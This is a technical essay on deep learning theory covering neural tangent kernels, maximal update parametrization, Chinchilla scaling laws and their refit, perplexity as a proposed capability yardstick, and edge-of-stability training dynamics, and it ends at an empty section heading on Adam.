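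They also found that, with 4,000 training images and the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The deterioration was stronger on a second task, with 1,000 images of house numbers and widths of up to 4,096. So the theorem correctly predicts how very wide networks behave, but the networks that people use perform better than their infinite-width limit. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while in nearly all real tasks the width is much smaller.

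The kernel of a real network changes for as long as the network learns. The network behaved like its starting kernel for about the first 140 batches, half a pass through the data, and then its behavior diverged from that kernel's. The kernel extracted at the end of training performs about as well as the network when fitted to the same data. A theory could in principle use this later kernel, but training has to produce it first. Even then, a kernel taken after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images had a lower exponent than the network.

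### Where the kernel does as well or better

The kernel is sometimes the stronger model. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, it led by almost 7 points at three layers. It also does well when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compares a 14-layer convolutional kernel with a 34-layer ResNet on random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel scored 36.57 percent and the ResNet 33.15 percent. With 1,280 images, the ResNet could overtake the kernel.

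Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a network can fit a few examples without moving far from its starting weights, so its linear approximation stays accurate and neither can perform much better than the other.

They also constructed tasks on which the linearized models did much better than the real networks. They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with the sign of one of the kernel's principal components. This result is unsurprising because the labels were chosen to suit the kernel, but it shows that feature learning can hurt. During training, the network's kernel rotates towards the labels, mostly along a single direction. The rotation speeds up fitting, and on ordinary image labels it improved some networks' accuracy. On the artificial labels, a kernel extracted after a few passes of training generalized far worse than the original kernel.

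Both the networks and the kernels were less accurate on these tasks when the labels depended on smaller components, and the networks took longer to fit those labels. So the kernel at the start of training can rank tasks by difficulty even where it poorly predicts the network's accuracy on each one.

### Maximal update parametrization

Features can still change during training in the infinite-width limit. The factor 1/√m in the earlier formula is a choice, and Chizat and colleagues calculated the effect of other choices. For a factor a(m), their measure κ is at most about 1/√m + 1/(m·a(m)). If a(m) = 1/√m, both terms go to zero as the network widens and training has to become lazy, but if a(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at about 1 and the limit can be rich.

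Several groups studied two-layer networks with the factor 1/m in 2018. Greg Yang and Edward Hu later extended the idea to networks of any depth, as a set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or µP. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, give the rules for SGD and for Adam, an optimizer that moves every weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. Relative to standard practice, a network of width m needs these changes:

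| Setting | First layer | Middle layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of starting weights | same | same | 1/m instead of 1/√m |
| Learning rate, SGD | × m | same | ÷ m |
| Learning rate, Adam | same | ÷ m | ÷ m |

Transformers, the networks behind language models, need one more change, in how they scale their attention scores.

A simple network with no activation function, f(x) = Σ vⱼuⱼx, can show the effect. In this example, it has 10,000 neurons and an input of 1, and it takes a gradient step in response to an error of one unit. Its features are the numbers uⱼ, which start at about 1.

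In the standard setup, each vⱼ starts at about 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, the step adds uⱼ to vⱼ and vⱼ to uⱼ. The output then changes by roughly the sum of the squared uⱼ, which is about 10,000, so training diverges. Dividing the learning rate by 10,000 reduces that change to about 1, but the features now move by only about a millionth, so training is lazy.

Under µP each vⱼ starts at about 0.0001. Its learning rate is 1/10,000, so it moves by about 0.0001, which matches its starting size. The learning rate for uⱼ is 10,000, so uⱼ moves by about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which also matches its starting size. The output changes by about 2, and the two layers contribute equally. Repeating the calculation with a million neurons gives the same changes in the features and the output.

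### Tuning a small model to train a large one

This independence from width helps in choosing hyperparameters. Suppose we multiply the sum of m random numbers by c, and choose the c that gives the best result in some later calculation. The best c for 100 numbers is wrong for 10,000, because the sum has grown. If we write c as a/√m, the best a is nearly the same for both. Yang and colleagues argue that µP does the same for the learning rate and several other hyperparameters. Networks of different widths then approximate the same limit, so the best setting for a narrow network should be nearly the best for a wide one.

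They first tested this on small networks. Widening a two-hidden-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 from 256 to 8,192 neurons shifted the best learning rate under the standard parametrization by about a factor of ten, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. Under µP, the best rate stayed the same, and wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones at the same learning rate. Vyas and colleagues later saw the opposite effect of width near the kernel limit.

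Then they applied it to language models. They tuned a model with 13 million weights and copied its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The result was better than the published one, and the whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. This again beat the published figures, and the tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the training. The experiments show that the copied settings were good, but not that they were the best possible, because a direct search on models of that size was not feasible.

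Transfer of this kind is an advance prediction, though it concerns where the best setting lies and not how low the loss will be.

Developers have widely adopted µP. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list open language models from several groups that used variants of it. They add that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, and that configuration files suggest Grok-2 used µP.

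### What the success of transfer confirms

Kosson and colleagues derive Adam's main rule for a single layer without any theory of infinite networks, which weakens the case for counting all this as evidence for the infinite-width theory. Suppose a neuron has m inputs, each +1 or −1, and random starting weights of about 1/√m. The weights are unrelated to the inputs, so the terms in the weighted sum mostly cancel and the sum is about 1. Adam moves every weight by about η in the direction that suits the current input, so the m changes add up to about ηm. To keep this change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/m.

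The success of the rule therefore supports the assumptions behind this short calculation at least as much as it supports the full theory. The theory adds a classification of all stable scalings, which allows only two kinds of limit, lazy and rich. Yang and colleagues also argue that µP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across widths. In practice, others seem to allow it too. Kosson and colleagues cite experiments by Everett and colleagues in which the standard parametrization, with a suitable learning rate for each layer, transferred as well as µP or better.

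The short calculation assumes that each update lines up with the inputs while the weights do not. Kosson and colleagues tested this while training LLaMA language models of different widths. It was true at the very start, but soon the updates and the weights were about equally aligned with the inputs at every width. From then on, µP's smaller learning rate makes a wide network's features change too slowly compared with those of a narrow one.

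Transfer works anyway, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. In the common version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength. The updates make the weights grow and the decay shrinks them, until their size settles at a value proportional to √(η/λ). An update of size η then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ).

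Suppose we make a network 16 times wider, so that µP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the fractional change per step falls by a factor of 4, which is what µP prescribes. If we also multiply λ by 16, the fractional change stays the same, which conflicts with µP. Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer well only when λ increases this way. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on models with up to a billion weights, trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and showed that increasing λ this way keeps the rate of feature change equal across widths.

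They argue that µP matters mainly at the beginning of training, where it acts like a warmup, a period of small steps before the learning rate reaches its full value. They could reproduce most of its benefit with a stronger explicit warmup. Yang and colleagues had listed weight decay among the settings that µP does not transfer.

This evidence about the mechanism is strong because it includes direct measurements of the quantities that µP makes assumptions about, though it comes from models much smaller than today's largest. It changes the explanation for the practical recipe but not the recipe itself. Someone who tunes a small model with µP and the right kind of weight decay still gets a good learning rate for the large one.

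Simon and colleagues (2026) also describe the theory of transfer as incomplete. The theorems concern the infinite-width limit, but the usefulness of transfer depends on how quickly the best hyperparameters stop changing at realistic widths. They point to early evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly under µP as width grows, and that these statistics largely determine the best hyperparameters. If this holds up, it would explain why the best hyperparameters also settle quickly.

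### What the kernel still explains

The NTK remains a good theory of networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, as they seem to during fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this is because earlier training has already rotated the kernel towards the original task. The weights for a similar task are then nearby, so the linear approximation only has to hold over a short distance.

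The formula f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ) also suits data attribution, which traces an output back to the training examples responsible for it, because each example has its own term in the sum. Linearized models also reproduce some puzzling behaviour of real networks, such as double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. Double descent therefore does not require feature learning. Theorists can accurately predict the average test error of linearized models from the kernel and the structure of the data.

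In these cases the kernel works as an effective theory, which can be used when the features change little. It does not provide a guarantee for networks trained from scratch, because its assumptions do not hold for them. The proofs are still correct, but they apply to infinitely wide networks, and only experiments could show whether a real network behaves the same way.

### Choosing a limit before trusting it

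Some of those experiments took little computation. Chizat and colleagues' κ requires no training, and a small κ ensures that training is lazy, though a large one does not rule it out. The calculation with the tiny linear network is even simpler, showing in a few lines which quantities shrink to zero as the width grows. If the change in the features is one of them, the limit cannot explain anything that depends on feature learning.

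Simon and colleagues describe a belief common among theorists, the "Discretization Hypothesis", that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model on a coarse grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. If so, making a network larger should generally improve it. The networks that got worse as they approached the kernel limit are evidence against that limit, but not against infinite limits in general. The hypothesis would fail only if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide, and feature learning doesn't require finite size, since µP provides it at any width.

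µP itself shows that it is not enough for a limit to keep the features moving. Its assumption about alignment holds for an infinitely wide network with a fixed batch size. Kosson and colleagues found that it can fail when the batch is large relative to the width, which is common in practice. The kernel theory has the same weakness with respect to the size of the training set. In both cases the theorem sends the width to infinity and holds the other quantity fixed, although developers usually increase the two together. Simon and colleagues therefore expect a theory of hyperparameter transfer to need joint limits, in which width and data grow at a fixed ratio.

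## Forecasting a training run with scaling laws

Developers can use maximal update parametrization to choose a learning rate for a large model, but not to predict how good the model will be. For that, they fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses of small training runs and extend it to a large one. Scaling laws have produced the most successful predictions in deep learning, although nobody can fully explain why they work.

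### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss in nats per token. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

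Take a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. The forecast is

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The main use of the formula is to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model that is 1 percent larger has to make do with about 1 percent fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the best division the two changes cancel:

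α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had used an earlier scaling law to recommend that developers with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached. That made training on less data look less effective than it is.

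Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. They calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion weights would make better use of the same computation, so they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is strong evidence for their method, although they acknowledge that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at that scale.

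### A refit and its error bars

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that they disagreed with two other methods in the original paper for finding the best model size. They recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colors of the dots in one of the paper's figures, and fitted the same formula again:

| Constant | Published | Refit | Standard error of refit |
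|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The new constants raise the forecast loss for Chinchilla only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but they change its breakdown. With the published constants, the shortage of data added twice as much loss as the shortage of weights. In the refit, the two add about the same amount, with a data term of 0.075 and a size term of 0.082.

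The refit changes the recommended ratio of data to weights. With the published constants, the two sides of the balance equation are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so it should have had fewer weights and more data. The best ratio would be about 70 tokens per weight, and Chinchilla had 20. With the refitted constants, both sides are about 0.028, so 20 tokens per weight is close to the best ratio, which agrees with the other two methods.

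The forecasts from the two sets of constants also move further apart for larger training runs. For a model with 100 times as many weights as Chinchilla and 100 times as much data, the published constants give a loss of 1.75 and the refit gives 1.85. The difference has grown from 0.04 to 0.10, and most of it now comes from the different values of E.

Part of the error came from rounding. The fitted β was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them. The average was so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

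The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann's group estimated their uncertainty by resampling the runs and refitting the formula each time, but every refit stopped near its starting point, so the estimates were almost identical. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500. The range Besiroglu's group reports is about fifty times wider.

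Even correct error bars measure only how uncertain the constants are if the formula is right. The formula fit badly for five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per weight, and the refit excluded them. Where the formula does fit well, the data still do not determine every constant precisely. The standard error of B is more than half of B, because raising B and β together barely changes the curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) links this kind of problem to the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different models describe the same data about equally well.

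### How errors grow with distance

A scaling law's good fit to existing training runs is weak evidence that it will accurately forecast runs outside the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when it is fitted to all of them. But when it is fitted only to the smaller runs and used to predict the larger ones, its errors grow with the difference in compute between the two groups.

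*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on several collections of runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside it. The newer formula is barely more accurate that far out. But when both are fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range is about six times that of the newer formula. A developer who looked only at how well the formulas fit would have little reason to expect such a difference.

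The advice about how to divide computation between weights and tokens is more reliable than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds under several changes to the analysis. One reason is that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to weights is almost the same for every compute budget.

### The GPT-4 forecast

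OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known forecast of this kind. Before training ended, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own computer code that was not in the training data. OpenAI used a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of computation, and fitted it to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation because the report does not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training computation.

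OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model passes a problem if its code runs correctly. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

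In a third task, Hindsight Neglect, a model must answer whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when a good bet happened to lose or a bad bet happened to win. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. Extending that trend would have predicted even lower accuracy for GPT-4, but it got almost every question right.

Later work extended forecasts from the final loss to the whole course of training. Shikai Qiu, Lechao Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared the loss curves of models of different sizes, each trained for a time suited to its size. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve, then rescaled the curve so that the remaining loss and the computation both equal 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves were almost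 identical.

The Chinchilla formula offers a partial explanation. Suppose a model has received a fraction x of its tokens. If its size and data satisfy the balance equation, its loss above E, divided by the final value, is

(β + α x^(−β)) / (α + β)

N has dropped out, so the shape is the same for every size. With the refitted constants, this excess loss is about 14 percent higher at the halfway point than at the end for any such model. The calculation ignores the learning rate schedule, which also affects the curves. In the experiments, lowering the learning rate during training made the curves for different sizes agree more closely than curves from repeated runs of one model with different random seeds.

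The collapse fails when someone scales the hyperparameters badly, so developers can also use it to detect trouble in a large run from the shape of its curve, long before the run ends. But they have to start the run to see the departure, and the departure does not identify the cause.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is easy to forecast partly because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens. A benchmark score depends on a much smaller set of questions, and often counts an answer only if all of it is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If improving the model raises that probability from 0.7 to 0.8 and then to 0.9, the loss falls smoothly, but the share of fully correct answers rises steeply, from 3 to 11 to 35 percent.

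In this example, the logarithm of the score is ten times the logarithm of the probability for a single token, so it changes as smoothly as the loss. That may be why OpenAI forecast the logarithm of the pass rate. Using the logarithm doesn't help with problems that small models never solve, because there is no trend in the pass rate to extrapolate.

A lower loss does not improve every score either. Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and better in 51.

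In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. Only 39 percent of the tasks closely followed a simple curve of the kind forecasting requires. On others, performance got worse with scale, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless choices, such as which text to measure the loss on, could change the trend completely. So a forecaster first has to know whether the task follows a simple curve, which the fitted loss curve does not show.

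Specific behaviors are even harder to forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference even though Chinchilla predicts text better. Knowing the loss in advance would therefore not have helped to forecast how toxic either model's text would be. Other behaviors appear only after fine-tuning, which these formulas do not cover.

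### Perplexity as a yardstick for frontier models

In late 2026, the gap between loss and capability became a policy question. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. At a loss of 1.94 it is about 7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A week later, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for broadly similar limits. They want laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become and to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

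Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's codebase, measured before any later training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. This loose forecast specifies no task or score, so it would be hard to show that it had failed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

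Jared Kaplan, of the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

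| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower score than o3, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

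Even the lower bound depends on honest measurement. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support the proposal as part of a larger set of limits, and think an outside auditor would notice crude tricks.

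They also list the weaknesses Pachocki concedes. One is that nobody knows the floor, E in the Chinchilla formula. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove less than a quarter of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove more than half. Besiroglu's group had to revise the estimated floor by 0.13 even with hundreds of runs from a controlled experiment, so estimating it from 13 models that differ in many ways would be much harder.

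Scaling laws can still forecast loss, but that forecast covers a shrinking share of what people want to know about a new model, because more of the improvement now comes after pretraining.

### What the curve leaves unexplained

OpenAI's figures also suggest that a trend can change suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. If the change is real, the earlier points showed no sign of it.

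A Chinchilla-style law differs from a trend over time and could still hold despite the break. OpenAI may have used more computation or data. But it may also have found better training methods, which would change the law's constants. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed, because better algorithms contributed more than extra hardware. The formula has no term for better algorithms, so researchers must fit it again for each new training recipe.

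The formula also doesn't explain why its exponents have the values they do. Researchers fit α and β to the training runs, and the formula could have accommodated values of 0.2 and 0.5 just as easily. It resembles an effective theory in replacing billions of weights with N and D, but it doesn't specify the limits within which it works. For instance, researchers discovered that it fails below 0.4 tokens per weight only by training models in that range.

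Simon and colleagues reply that many laws of physics began this way. Kepler fitted observations to find that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, and Boyle found by experiment that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Explanations came decades or more later. Simon and colleagues think the regularity of the loss strongly suggests that it has a simple explanation too.

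The precedent is a good reason to take scaling laws seriously, but it leaves out simple empirical laws that later failed. Eighteenth-century astronomers also had the Titius–Bode law, a simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun. It correctly predicted the orbits of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but it was off by almost 30 percent for Neptune, and no accepted theory ever explained it. Its early successes looked much like those of Kepler's law. But Kepler's law has the same exponent for every planet and for the moons of Jupiter, whereas the exponents of scaling laws differ between datasets and may depend on the architecture and the optimizer.

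Newton derived the exponent in Kepler's law from the way gravity weakens with distance, and explained that the law is slightly inaccurate because the planets attract one another and the sun. A comparable theory of scaling would predict α and β before anyone fits them and identify which changes in data or training alter them. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data vary and power laws hidden in the task itself. None can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings, though recent work has started to derive these exponents from the statistics of text.

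## The edge of stability: predicting the path of training

A scaling law predicts the loss at the end of training, but not the path the weights take during it. In 2021 researchers measured a regularity in the curvature of the loss, and a year later others explained how training maintains it. That explanation led to an equation with no fitted constants that predicts the path the weights take in real networks.

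### When a step is too long

Suppose the loss is a parabola in a single weight x, L(x) = ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The slope at x is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x.

With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but still lands closer to it. With a curvature of 20, the factor is −1 and x jumps back and forth forever. With a curvature of 21, each step lands 10 percent farther away on the opposite side, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as at the start. In general, training on a parabola diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

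A network's training loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Its sharpness is the largest curvature, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Over short distances the loss is roughly quadratic in the weights, so the stability threshold for a quadratic should apply. Textbooks therefore advised keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness.

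### Training at the threshold

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training examples at every step and so involves no randomness. They set η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200.

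The sharpness climbed until it reached 200, a rise Cohen's group calls progressive sharpening. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many brief increases. The group named this regime the edge of stability.

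They found the same behaviour in eleven architectures with two loss functions each, and in a transformer trained on text. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off at the new threshold.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge but makes training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on all of CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

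### Self-stabilization

A parabola cannot account for the recovery, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained it by including the next term in the approximation, the cubic one, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect:

L(x, y) = ½(20 + y)x² − ½y

This loss is shaped like a valley that runs in the y direction, and x is the distance from the valley floor. The curvature across the valley is 20 + y, so the valley narrows as y increases. The last term makes the floor slope down towards the narrow end. With η = 0.1, a step of gradient descent makes these changes:

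x → −(1 + 0.1y)x

y → y + 0.05(1 − x²)

If training starts close to the valley floor, it goes through a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, y rises by about 0.05 per step and the valley narrows. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once y is above 0, the curvature exceeds 20, so x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. Once x is more than 1 from the floor, y starts to fall. High on the valley walls, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so gradient descent moves towards the wide end. At a distance of 3, y falls by 0.4 per step.
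4. Once y is below 0, the swings shrink until x is tiny again.

Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization, and their equations for the cycle have the same form as a standard predator-prey model. The feedback doesn't require the loss to come from a neural network. Only the first step of the cycle, the rise in sharpness, is specific to certain kinds of loss.

In a network, training also continues along the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one direction is at the threshold. In practice, several directions usually reach it, and the swings along them interact in complicated, often chaotic ways.

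### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to follow each swing and derived an equation for the average position of the weights. If the weights are displaced by x from their average position w, along the sharpest direction u, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness. The middle term produces the swings. Averaged over many steps it disappears, because displacements to either side cancel. The last term survives because x² is never negative. With σ² for the average of x², the central flow is

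dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The first term alone is gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Cohen and Damian's group did not fit σ² to the run. Only one value makes this push exactly cancel progressive sharpening, so that the sharpness stays at 2/η:

σ² = 2α/β, where α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖²

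In the valley example, α is ½ and β is 1, so σ² is 1, which matches the distance at which y stops changing. When several directions are at the edge, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and the same kind of reasoning determines it uniquely. When no direction is at the edge, the extra term is zero.

Tests of the central flow covered six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 images, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. For each, the optimizer and the central flow started from the same weights. In one run of the vision transformer, the sharpness reached the threshold at about step 2,900, and the curvature in a second direction did so at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed training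 loss and the size of the swings in each direction, even with three directions at the edge of stability.

This is a demanding test, since errors in σ² would accumulate over thousands of steps and there was no constant to adjust. Cohen and Damian's group imposed the limit of 2/η on the flow because experiments had already shown it, so the level sharpness is a retrodiction. The path of the weights and the size of the swings are predictions.

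The central flow also shows that a higher learning rate both moves the weights faster and confines them to regions of lower sharpness, so it changes which network training produces. Although the measured loss often goes up, the loss along the central flow provably never increases.

The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate increases. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges, but the flow never does. The flow is also less accurate after large spikes, in networks with abrupt activation functions such as ReLU, and often with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a related equation that lets the swings lag behind the sharpness. This equation reproduces the sharpness's initial overshoot of 2/η, which the central flow leaves out. In a test on a convolutional network, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either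 did to the real weights, which suggests they share a source of error.

### Minibatches

Developers almost never use full-batch training. With SGD, the sharpness settles below 2/η, and it settles lower when the batches are smaller. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the self-stabilization cycle. The average of x² must still be 2α/β for the sharpness to hold steady, but random errors in the gradient now supply part of it. The swings would otherwise have to shrink, which requires a sharpness below the threshold. They derive the size of the gap:

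gap = ηβs² / (4α)

Here s² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. In the valley example, a variance of 20 would lower the typical curvature from 20 to about 19.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a threshold of 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with full-batch training and 131 with batches of 50. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, halving the batch should double the gap. In the fully connected network, halving the batch multiplied the gap by about 2.4 and the noise variance by about 2.3, so most of the discrepancy seems to come from the assumption about the noise, not the formula.

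The evidence supports the formula's proportions better than its absolute values, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge are sensitive to how one measures α. Another quantity, "batch sharpness", may suit SGD better. It is the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, and *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) found that it levels off at 2/η. Extending the central flow to SGD may be harder, because it isn't clear that the weights swing around any single smooth path.

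### Adam

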